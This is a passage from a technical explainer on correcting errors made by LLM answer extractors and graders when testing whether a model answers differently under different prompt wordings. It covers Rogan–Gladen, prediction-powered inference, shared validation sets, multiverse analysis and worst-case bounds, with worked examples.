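| Insistent | 51.0% | 1.000 | 0.821 | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| Gap (points) | 11.3 | | | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The error rates for each prompt were estimated from only 48 responses, of which 25 under the neutral prompt and 28 under the insistent one had no unsupported claim. The 95 percent interval for the corrected gap ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. When the reference model labelled all 300 pairs of responses, the interval was 2.1 to 11.8 points. With validation sets this small, it is better to label more of the test responses than to correct the scorer's output.

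### Dividing the labels between categories

When human labels limit the test, it matters which answers the readers label. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate extractor, the confidence interval for one rate is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √κ

where κ is the extractor's error rate on true "no" answers divided by its error rate on true "yes" answers. The rule assigns more labels to the more common category, and to the one that the extractor misreads more often. For wording A, κ is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so a budget of 200 labels should be divided into about 144 "yes" and 56 "no" answers. For wording B, the rule gives 119 and 81.

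Since κ is unknown, the procedure begins with a pilot, for example ten answers from each category, and uses it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the categories. A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate, because an extractor that misreads 10 percent of "yes" answers still has about a 35 percent chance of reading all ten correctly.

Dividing the labels in this way reduces the standard error of the corrected gap from 3.3 to 3.1 points. The rule applies to a single rate, but a comparison also allows labels to be moved from one wording to the other. Because the extractor makes more mistakes on wording A, assigning about 260 of the 400 labels to that wording would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points. These gains are small compared with the effect of collecting more labels.

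The rule is also harder to follow than it seems, because nobody knows an answer's true category until someone has read it. To find 100 true "no" answers to wording A, readers would have to label about 333 randomly chosen answers. Choosing answers by their recorded category instead distorts the estimated error rates. If readers labelled 100 answers that the extractor had recorded as "yes" and 100 that it had recorded as "no", its sensitivity would appear to be 0.83 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.97 instead of 0.95. The corrected "yes" rate for wording A would then be 0.77 instead of 0.70. The tester can prevent this distortion by weighting each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents. With 1,290 recorded "yes" and 710 recorded "no" answers, and 100 of each labelled, the weights would be 12.9 and 7.1.

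### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure error rates. But if readers label a random sample of the answers, their labels also show directly how many answers mean "yes". Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of this. It takes the extractor's rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the extractor's average error on the labelled ones:

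PPI estimate = recorded rate, unlabelled − (recorded rate, labelled − human rate, labelled)

Suppose readers label a random 200 of the 2,000 answers to wording A and find that 138 (69 percent) mean "yes". The extractor recorded "yes" for 127 of the same 200 (63.5 percent) and for 64.5 percent of the other 1,800. The corrected estimate of the "yes" rate is 0.645 − (0.635 − 0.69) = 0.70.

PPI++ is a later version with an adjustable weight λ:

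PPI++ estimate = human rate, labelled + λ × (recorded rate, unlabelled − recorded rate, labelled)

It starts from the human labels and uses the extractor to check whether the labelled sample is typical. In the example, the extractor recorded "yes" slightly less often in the labelled sample than in the rest, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few "yes" answers, so the estimate goes up. With λ = 1 this is the same as PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the extractor. The best weight is

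λ = n/(n + m) × covariance of human and recorded labels / variance of recorded labels

where n is the number of unlabelled answers and m the number of labelled ones. For an accurate extractor and many unlabelled answers, it is close to 1. For wording A it is about 0.70, which gives an estimate of 0.69 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.697.

To compare two wordings, the tester calculates an estimate for each from its own labelled answers, subtracts one from the other and adds the variances. With 200 randomly chosen labels per wording, the methods compare as follows for the school question:

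| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels per wording alone | 4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2 |
| PPI | 2.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weights | 2.6 |
| Human labels for all 2,000 answers per wording | 1.4 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the extractor is perfect, and PPI++ generally has a smaller variance than PPI. With two categories, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve. Estimating the true rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, using all the data, achieves the same variance.

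The methods differ most when the extractor is poor. When Chen and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, the intervals from Rogan–Gladen were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Lee and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen can be worse than discarding the grader. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71 for the correction to beat the same number of human labels, even with a true rate of 0.5 and unlimited model answers. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. PPI++ avoids this problem because it can give a poor extractor a weight near zero.

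Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, for three comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 414 to 494 votes each. They treated a random 10 percent of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits of the votes, the 90 percent intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals barely narrow down a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, so graders this weak appear to have contributed nothing useful.

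### When the labelled answers are not a random sample

PPI and PPI++ are more precise because they assume more. The labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers to that wording, or the tester has to weight them to represent all the answers. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the extractor's error rates within each true category are the same in the validation set as in the test, so the validation set can contain any mix of "yes" and "no".

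Suppose 70 percent of the test answers to wording A mean "yes", but the validation set for that wording has 100 true "yes" and 100 true "no" answers. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 0.70 on average. PPI gives 0.67, because it takes the average error from a set with too many "no" answers. PPI++ gives 0.63, because it starts from the human "yes" rate of 0.50 in the validation set. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a true rate of 0.5 in the test and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the validation set. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

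The two papers recommend different methods because they consider different situations. A tester who has not yet collected labels can label a random sample of the answers to each wording and use PPI++. A tester who already has a validation set with a different mix of categories should use Rogan–Gladen, if the extractor is good enough.

### Correcting parser errors in a study of dialogue

Kartáč and colleagues used PPI to compare prompts. They gave eight models the same travel problems as isolated tasks and as part of a conversation with a travel assistant, with and without an instruction to be brief. Qwen3 30B extracted the answers. For every combination of task, model and setup, they checked 30 extractions by hand, 5,760 in total, and corrected any mistakes. Extraction accuracy ranged from 94.9 to 98.8 percent across the eight tasks. Two annotators who both checked 160 extractions agreed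 closely (kappa 0.94).

The correction was applied separately to each combination, so that an extractor that made more mistakes on conversational replies would not create a false difference between setups. After the correction, most models still scored significantly lower in conversation than on isolated tasks, which is expected because parsing errors of 1 to 5 percent are too small to explain a large drop.

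Thirty labels per combination is a small sample. A single parsing mistake among them can change the corrected score by 3.3 points. If the parser is right 96.5 percent of the time, about a third of samples of this size will contain no mistakes, and the correction will be zero. Averaging over the eight tasks gives 240 labels per model and setup, so the overall scores are more reliable than those for single tasks.

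### Correcting the rate of similar criticisms in peer reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used Rogan–Gladen to correct the results of a grader that judged whether two texts meant the same thing. They collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals and split the reviews into single criticisms. GPT-5.4 then judged 65,704 pairs of criticisms. A pair counted as similar if both criticisms made the same point about the same part of a paper.

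Kim and colleagues measured the grader's error rates on 164 pairs that they had labelled from experts' comments. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. The corrected rate is therefore approximately (recorded rate − 0.032) / 0.840. For criticisms by different reviewers, the results were:

| Pair of reviewers | Recorded as similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
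|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halved the overlap rate for two humans but hardly changed it for two AI models, because false positives make up a large share of the pairs recorded as similar when few pairs truly are. This raised the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate from 3.5 to about six.

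Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals using a bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions. In each repetition, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement and drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity. The interval for two humans is wide partly because the specificity depends on just three mistakes. With two mistakes, the corrected rate would have been 4.6 percent, and with four, 2.1 percent. That interval begins at exactly 0 because Kim and colleagues replaced negative rates with zero.

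Rogan–Gladen was the right choice for this validation set because similar pairs made up 43 percent of it, but only a few percent of the pairs that involved a human reviewer. The grader produced more false negatives than false positives in the validation set, so PPI would have raised the rate for two humans from 6.0 to 9.7 percent instead of lowering it.

The correction still depends on the grader having the same error rates for every type of pair. The validation set contained 85 pairs of AI criticisms and 79 pairs of an AI and a human criticism, but no pairs of two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues say it is plausible but untested that the same error rates apply to human pairs. If the grader's specificity on human pairs were 0.95 instead of 0.968, the corrected rate for those pairs would be about 1.2 percent instead of 3.4 percent.

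## Whether one validation set can serve every wording

If each wording has its own validation set of 200 labels, ten wordings of the school question need 2,000 labels. A tester could reduce this to 200 by measuring the extractor's error rates once and applying them to every wording. This is correct only if, for answers in the same true category, the extractor's error rates are the same under every wording. The tester is then assuming that there are no wording-dependent errors, which are the kind most likely to make a consistent model look inconsistent.

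*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that many researchers treat sensitivity and specificity as constant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* justifies a similar assumption on the grounds that testers usually run the same grader with the same instructions on the validation and test answers. But even with the same grader, a new wording can change the texts that the grader reads.

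### One set of error rates for both wordings

In the example of the false gap, the extractor's sensitivity was 0.90 under wording A and 0.98 under wording B, and its specificity was 0.95 under both. A validation set with equal numbers of true "yes" answers from each wording would give a pooled sensitivity of about 0.94. Correcting both recorded rates with this figure gives

A: (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.595 / 0.89 = 0.669

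B: (0.701 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.651 / 0.89 = 0.731

Both true rates are 0.70. The corrected gap is 6.3 points, which is larger than the 5.6 points before the correction.

This happens because a correction with shared error rates only divides the recorded gap by J. Dividing by a J below 1 can enlarge a gap, but it can't remove a false one or reveal a real change that the errors have hidden. In the earlier example, the true rate fell from 0.70 to 0.64 but both recorded rates were about 0.645, so the shared correction still gives a gap of about zero.

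The shared correction also barely lowers the test's false-positive rate. With 2,000 answers per wording and 400 pooled labels, the consistent model would fail the test about 96 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent without correction. If the errors are uniform, the uncorrected test is already valid. A shared validation set is therefore useful only for estimating the size of a gap that the tester has other reasons to believe is real.

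### Fiedler's comparison of two models

The most detailed study of shared validation is by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. It compares two models that answer the same questions, not two wordings given to one model. Fiedler derives the bias that results when a tester corrects the recorded rate for A with error rates measured on B:

bias = [p × (sensitivity A − sensitivity B) − (1 − p) × (specificity A − specificity B)] / J under B

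where p is the true rate for A. The part in square brackets is the false gap derived earlier, so the shared correction divides the false gap by J. A false gap of 3 points becomes 3.3 points if J is 0.9 and 10 points if J is 0.3.

PPI++ does not avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that if it is used with labels from another model, it is unbiased only when its weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

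In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other. When the models' J differed by only 0.05, the 95 percent intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. In a second set, one model's J was 0.3 and the other's ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. When the second model's J was 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than no correction. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but gave wide intervals, while PPI++ with separate labels stayed close to 95 percent coverage throughout. The simulations were a fairly mild test because sensitivity and specificity were always equal, so their effects partly cancelled.

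Fiedler then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each answer's reasoning without its final letter and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option. A random third of the questions served for validation. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an older model with existing labels and Gemma a newcomer. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were as follows, in points with 95 percent intervals:

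| Subject | True difference | No correction | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−4.5 to +6.8) |
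| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.7 (−1.0 to +10.2) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The grader accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's, so the recorded difference had the wrong sign even before the correction. The correction then divided that difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made it 2.6 times as large. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the shared correction gave −21.8 points, and the interval again excluded zero.

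PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overestimated the difference. Gemma's J was only 0.09 with Mistral Large, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled answers. The other grader led to nearly the same overestimate (+13.3). Gemma probably happened to do unusually well, relative to Qwen, on the one-third of questions that had labels.

In mathematics, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, but the shared correction made Gemma appear significantly worse with either grader. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 7.3 points too low. Most of that error comes from the mismatch in error rates, which Fiedler's formula predicts would lower the estimate by 5.4 points.

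The task may partly explain the low values of J. If a model chose the right letter after faulty reasoning, a grader that rejected the reasoning was following its instructions, but the comparison counts the rejection as an error.

### J and the gap in J as diagnostics

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between them, both with confidence intervals. For a consistency test, the tester would calculate J for each wording and the difference between wordings. A low J is a sign that any corrected rate will be imprecise, and a clear difference in J is a reason not to share error rates. In biology the difference was clear, at −0.29 with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

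It gave no such warning in mathematics, where the intervals for both graders included zero. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a validation set. It is not sufficient partly because validation sets are too small to detect differences that matter. In the school example, J is 0.85 under wording A and 0.93 under wording B. With 100 true "yes" and 100 true "no" answers per wording, the interval for the gap in J would exclude zero just over 40 percent of the time. The consistency test, with 2,000 answers per wording, would detect the false gap caused by this difference 97 percent of the time.

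Two wordings can also have the same J but different error rates. In the earlier case, wording B raises sensitivity by 8 points and lowers specificity by 8, so J stays at 0.85, but applying the same correction to both wordings widens the false gap from 8 points to 9.4.

In Fiedler's engineering results with Mistral Large as the grader, the interval for the gap in J included zero. But the grader's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The shared correction turned a true difference of 1.2 points into one of 20.8 points. In mathematics, comparing sensitivities would have given a warning with Mistral Large as the grader, but not with Gemma 4 31B. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better than comparing J, but it can still miss a problem.

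A more direct check takes a random sample of the answers to each wording and compares the extractor's average error (recorded label minus human label) across wordings. The difference between these averages estimates how many points the extractor contributes to the recorded gap. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar check for different versions of a system. It labels a small sample of each version's output, tests whether the average error is zero, and recalibrates or gives no estimate if the test fails. In the school example, with 200 labels per wording, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The check would detect a false gap of 5.6 points about two times in three, but would be far too imprecise to rule out one of 2 points.

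### From two models to two wordings

The same algebra applies to wordings as to models, because it doesn't depend on how the two sets of answers differ. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two versions of one product, including versions with different prompts. In one calculation, a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, and its sensitivity falls to 0.87 on the new one. The true success rate rises from 63 to 65 percent, but the measured rate falls by a quarter of a point. Schultzberg chose these error rates for illustration and did not measure them.

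The size of the mismatch needs testing. One model's answers to two wordings probably differ less in style than answers from two companies' models, so the error rates may also differ less. Extracting a plain "yes" or "no" is also easier than judging reasoning, so J should usually be well above the values in Fiedler's study, and dividing by it will magnify errors less. But a consistency test looks for small effects, and a mismatch of a few percentage points is enough to create a false one.

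Schultzberg also shows that the false gap can't exceed the difference in sensitivity or the difference in specificity between wordings, whichever is larger. If a tester could show that both differences are at most 2 points, the false gap would be at most 2 points too. With a sensitivity of 0.90 under both wordings, estimating the difference in sensitivity with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2 points would take about 1,730 labeled true "yes" answers per wording. The test itself contains only about 1,400. For a single comparison, showing that the wordings can share a validation set would therefore take more labels than sharing would avoid. It could be worthwhile for a team that runs the same extractor on the same model and wordings many times.

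*Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, a paper on medical data, recommends combining the validation samples of different groups if their error rates look similar. This is reasonable for estimating an effect across groups, where the gain in precision may justify a modest bias. In a consistency test, however, the wordings are the groups being compared, so any remaining difference in their error rates directly affects the result.

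### Designing the validation sample

The safest design draws validation answers at random from every wording. Labels collected for other purposes, such as debugging the parser, are a poor substitute because nobody knows how likely each answer was to be chosen. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) addresses this problem in health records with different estimators, because the standard ones it describes assume a simple random validation sample.

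Labellers should not know which wording produced an answer. Epidemiologists have found that interviewers who know which people were exposed to a risk may ask them about illness differently, as *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* of a review on pesticides explains. A labeller who expects wording B to produce more agreement could read its hedged answers as "yes". The tester should mix the answers from all wordings in random order and show the same neutral version of the question with each one. Models often begin by repeating the question, which reveals the wording, so the tester should remove these openings where doing so doesn't change the meaning. The tester should also hide the extractor's label so that it doesn't influence the labeller.

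A simple random sample contains few of the answers that cause the most trouble. If 5 percent of the 2,000 answers to wording A are unreadable, a random 200 will include about ten of them. The tester could instead label 60 of the 100 unreadable answers and 140 of the 1,900 readable ones. Each labelled answer then represents 100/60 = 1.7 answers in the first group and 1,900/140 = 13.6 in the second. If 30 of the 60 and 98 of the 140 mean "yes", the estimated "yes" rate is

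0.05 × 30/60 + 0.95 × 98/140 = 0.69

Without the weights, the estimate would be 128/200 = 0.64. Sensitivity and specificity need the same weights. Oversampling can also improve precision. In simulations with errors in two variables, *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) found standard errors roughly 6 to 15 percent smaller with samples balanced across the recorded categories than with simple random samples.

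At least two people should label part of the sample independently, and the tester should calculate their agreement for each wording. If they disagree on 2 percent of answers to wording A and 8 percent of answers to wording B, the answers to B are more ambiguous, and the rubric probably needs another rule. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because people who follow the same rubric can make the same mistake. Adding language models as labellers only partly solves this, because their errors are correlated too.

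### Errors in the human labels

If human labels contain errors, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe how well the extractor agrees with the labellers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose labellers misread 3 percent of the answers in each category, independently of the extractor. For wording A, measured sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.889, and measured specificity from 0.95 to 0.893. Specificity falls more because most answers are truly "yes", so misread "yes" answers make up about 7 percent of the answers labelled "no".

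Correcting the recorded rate of 0.645 with these figures gives 0.688, the share of answers the labellers would have called "yes". If the labellers' errors are the same under both wordings, a consistent model still looks consistent, and a real gap appears 6 percent smaller. But if the labellers recognize 97 percent of the true "yes" answers to wording A and 99 percent of those to wording B, the correction creates a false gap of 1.4 points.

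A tester who knows the labellers' error rates can correct for them by inverting a second matrix, provided that the labellers' errors are independent of the extractor's within each true category. That condition is doubtful for hedged answers, which tend to mislead both people and graders. When the labellers and the extractor make the same mistakes, the extractor looks more accurate than it is. If several people have labelled the same answers, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate the true categories and each labeller's misclassification matrix together. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes this method, which also assumes that the labellers make their errors independently.

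### Many wordings and few labels

With dozens of wordings, even 100 labels for each may be too many to collect. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each wording's error rate as a weighted average of its own observed rate and the average over all wordings. It assumes that the error rates vary around a common mean and that no wording is very different from the rest.

Suppose the sensitivities of many wordings have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the tester has 50 true "yes" answers for each. An estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.042, so the best weight on a wording's own estimate is

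0.03² / (0.03² + 0.042²) ≈ 1/3

Partial pooling works worst for the wording that most needs its own correction. If one unusual wording has a sensitivity of 0.80, for example, partial pooling will estimate it at 0.867 on average. If that wording's true "yes" rate is 0.70, its corrected rate will then be about 0.64, hardly better than the 0.62 from a fully shared correction.

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) pools the results instead of the error rates. The method corrects each estimate with its own labels, then uses the data to choose how far to move it towards a value based on the machine predictions. This reduces the average error over many estimates, but *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) cautions that it can make the inference for any single estimate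 unreliable.

Emmenegger and colleagues studied whether models answer election questions differently when the user adds a statement such as "I am a Democrat." They made 72 comparisons between prompts, each with 186 pairs of answers. Five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning for 40 pairs per comparison, which took 14,400 ratings, and GPT-5-mini rated all the pairs. Averaging the corrections to GPT-5-mini's scores across comparisons would be biased if its errors differed even mildly between them, so the researchers used the other comparisons only to learn a curve that converts its scores into likely human scores. They then corrected the remaining average error with human ratings from the comparison in question. This gave narrower intervals than standard prediction-powered inference (PPI).

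The method is less useful when the extractor records only "yes" or "no", because a curve through two points is always a straight line. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the method improves on PPI++ only if the curve is not straight. To avoid this, a tester could ask the grader for a probability instead of a category. The tester could also take the PPI++ weight λ from the other wordings, since a badly chosen weight widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. In tests that used a second model in place of the human raters, choosing λ from a very small sample of the comparison's own labels produced intervals that were too narrow.

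The tester can also group the answers by form. In the school example, the parser's sensitivity differed between wordings only because the mix of plain and roundabout answers did. If a simple rule can sort the answers by form, the tester can measure the error rates for each form once, correct each group separately, and combine the groups in the proportions found under each wording. One validation set can then serve every wording, as long as the error rates within each form do not depend on the wording. Labelling a small random sample of answers from each wording can reveal large violations of this assumption, but not small ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly allows a grader's error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

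## Repeating the test under other extraction rules

A tester with too few human labels to correct the result can still find out how much it depends on the extraction rule. The method is to keep the stored answers and repeat the test under other reasonable rules:

1. Store the full text of every answer.
2. Before looking at any results, list the extraction rules that a careful tester might have used.
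3. Apply each rule to the same stored answers and rerun the whole test, including the repeat baseline if there is one.
4. Report the gap and the p-value for every rule on the list.

The answers have to stay the same when the extraction rule changes, because new answers would add sampling noise that the tester could not separate from the effect of the rule.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

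Psychologists developed this method for their own data, and Steegen and colleagues (2016) call it multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency*. They point out that researchers partly construct their data when they exclude participants, combine questions or divide people into groups. Each combination of reasonable choices produces a different data set, and a multiverse analysis runs the same test on all of them. This shows how robust a finding is and which choices it depends on.

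Steegen and colleagues used the example of a study of 275 women, which had found that fertility was related to religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). They identified five arbitrary choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. Where possible, they took the alternatives from the original researchers' other papers. The choices could be combined in 180 ways, but 60 of these were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce on average if there were no effect.

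*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a similar method with three steps. Researchers first identify all the analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. They then graph the results, and finally test them jointly. The graph usually orders the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one on hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

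A joint test is necessary because every rule is applied to the same answers, so ten significant results are not ten independent confirmations. The tester can shuffle the wording labels among the answers, as in the permutation test for clusters, and count how many rules give a significant gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many significant gaps as the original data. Each answer keeps the categories that the rules gave it, so no new grading is needed. Like the test for clusters, the joint test can only show that the texts differ between wordings, not that their meanings do.

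### Varying the parser, the grader or the threshold

The simplest analysis changes one part of the extraction at a time, such as the parser, the grader, the grading prompt or the fallback rule. Suppose a grader reads all 2,000 answers to each wording of the school question correctly and finds four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" without conditions | 60% | 52% |
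| "yes" with a condition, such as "provided the buses can be rescheduled" | 10% | 18% |
| "no" | 25% | 25% |
| refusal | 5% | 5% |

The tester still has to decide whether a conditional "yes" counts as "yes" or as no answer, and whether to drop answers in the "no answer" category or count them as "not yes". The four combinations give these results:

| Conditional "yes" | "No answer" category | "Yes" rate, A | "Yes" rate, B | Gap (points) | p-value |
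|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | dropped | 73.7% | 73.7% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| "yes" | "not yes" | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| no answer | dropped | 70.6% | 67.5% | −3.1 | 0.06 |
| no answer | "not yes" | 60.0% | 52.0% | −8.0 | below 0.001 |

The result depends mainly on how the tester treats conditional answers. All four rules extract the answers correctly, so more accurate extraction would not remove this dependence. The most informative conclusion is that the rewording made the model attach conditions more often but did not change how often it favoured a later start.

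For open questions, the tester can vary the threshold for counting two answers as equivalent. This threshold strongly affected the clusters in McCabe and colleagues' work. If the threshold is so strict that nearly every answer forms its own cluster, a non-significant result is not evidence of consistency.

An early demonstration with language models comes from Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*. They compared five ways of finding out which interpretation of a remark a model chooses, for example when the remark is ironic or metaphorical:

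- letting the model write an answer, which the researchers classified by hand
- calculating the probability of the full text of each option
- calculating the probability of each option's label, such as "A"
- having the model rate each option on a five-point scale
- comparing the embedding of each option with that of the question

Using label probabilities gave the best results for three of the four models, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it wrote its answers. The methods differed in more than extraction, because only one uses a written answer and some also changed the prompt. The study therefore shows that a model's measured choice depends on the method, but not how much of the difference comes from misreading written answers.

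### Separating the rule from the grader's noise

A grader's verdicts can change even when its instructions stay the same, so a comparison of grading prompts needs to run each prompt more than once. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how verdicts changed both between repeat runs and between prompts, using 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' answers. GPT-4.1, with its randomness set to zero, graded a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight versions of the instructions. The versions covered every combination of two sets of criteria and two output formats, with and without a task description. Yorke ran each version at least twice.

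Repeating the default instructions moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100, but it changed 21.2 percent of the outcomes (a win for either model or a tie). Changing one part of the instructions had these effects:

| Change to the instructions | Change in score (points) | Outcomes changed | Outcomes changed on repeating the new version | Excess over repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
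| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Ask for the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |

The last column subtracts the average of the repeat rates for the default and the new version. Without the repeats, the coding description would seem to change nearly a quarter of the outcomes, but most of those changes are the grader's ordinary noise.

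The version without reasoning also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not explain its effect alone. It repeated its own outcomes most reliably of the three, but it raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. Yorke had no human labels for these outcomes, so he or she couldn't determine which version was more accurate.

A tester who reports both "yes" rates and flip rates should recalculate both under every extraction rule, because a new grading prompt can change one much more than the other. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative rules in advance and reusing each one unchanged.

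### Worst-case bounds for unreadable answers

For a stricter check than trying several fallback rules, the tester can calculate the lowest and highest gaps that any assignment of the unreadable answers could produce. The share of "yes" answers to B minus the share to A is lowest when every unreadable answer to A counts as "yes" and every unreadable answer to B counts as "no". It is highest when these assignments are reversed.

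In the earlier example, 5 percent of the answers to wording A and 20 percent of those to wording B were unreadable, and 70 percent of the readable answers to each wording meant "yes". The true "yes" rate could therefore be between 66.5 and 71.5 percent under A and between 56 and 76 percent under B. The gap, B minus A, could be anywhere from 56 − 71.5 = −15.5 points to 76 − 66.5 = +9.5 points. Treating all unreadable answers as "yes", or all as "no", would give a narrower range of −10.5 to +4.5 points, because it ignores the possibility that unreadable answers mean different things under the two wordings.

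The width of the range is always the sum of the two unreadable shares, here 25 points. Having people read the unreadable answers narrows it, but collecting more answers does not. The bounds can be informative when the shares are small. If 1 percent of the answers are unreadable under each wording, and "yes" makes up 70 percent of the readable answers under the first wording and 60 percent under the second, the gap must be between −10.9 and −8.9 points, apart from sampling noise.

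Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, applied this method to a study of whether a grader's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models gave 84,088 yes/no judgements of code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 previous verdicts. The effect was −0.17 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points. (Temkit interprets the negative sign as a shift towards "no", but the paper's formula implies fewer "no" answers after a mostly negative history, so the direction is unclear.)

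The parser could not read 7.09 percent of the responses. The share was 9.71 percent in fresh conversations and between 6.29 and 7.38 percent after previous verdicts. The effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32, depending on how Temkit assigned these responses. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because every unreadable response would have to shift the result in the same direction. At −0.025, the evidence for a negative effect is weak. The 95 percent interval for the main estimate, which allows for similar responses to the same item, extends about 0.04 on either side, so an interval of that width around −0.025 would include zero.

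Worst-case bounds do not cover answers that the parser misreads. Temkit's first parser had broader search patterns for "no" than for "yes" and always looked for "no" first. A replacement that treated both categories alike changed 1,643 of 75,898 responses from "no" to "yes", and the effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. Bounds based on the first parser would have counted all 1,643 as "no".

### How large an error would explain the finding away

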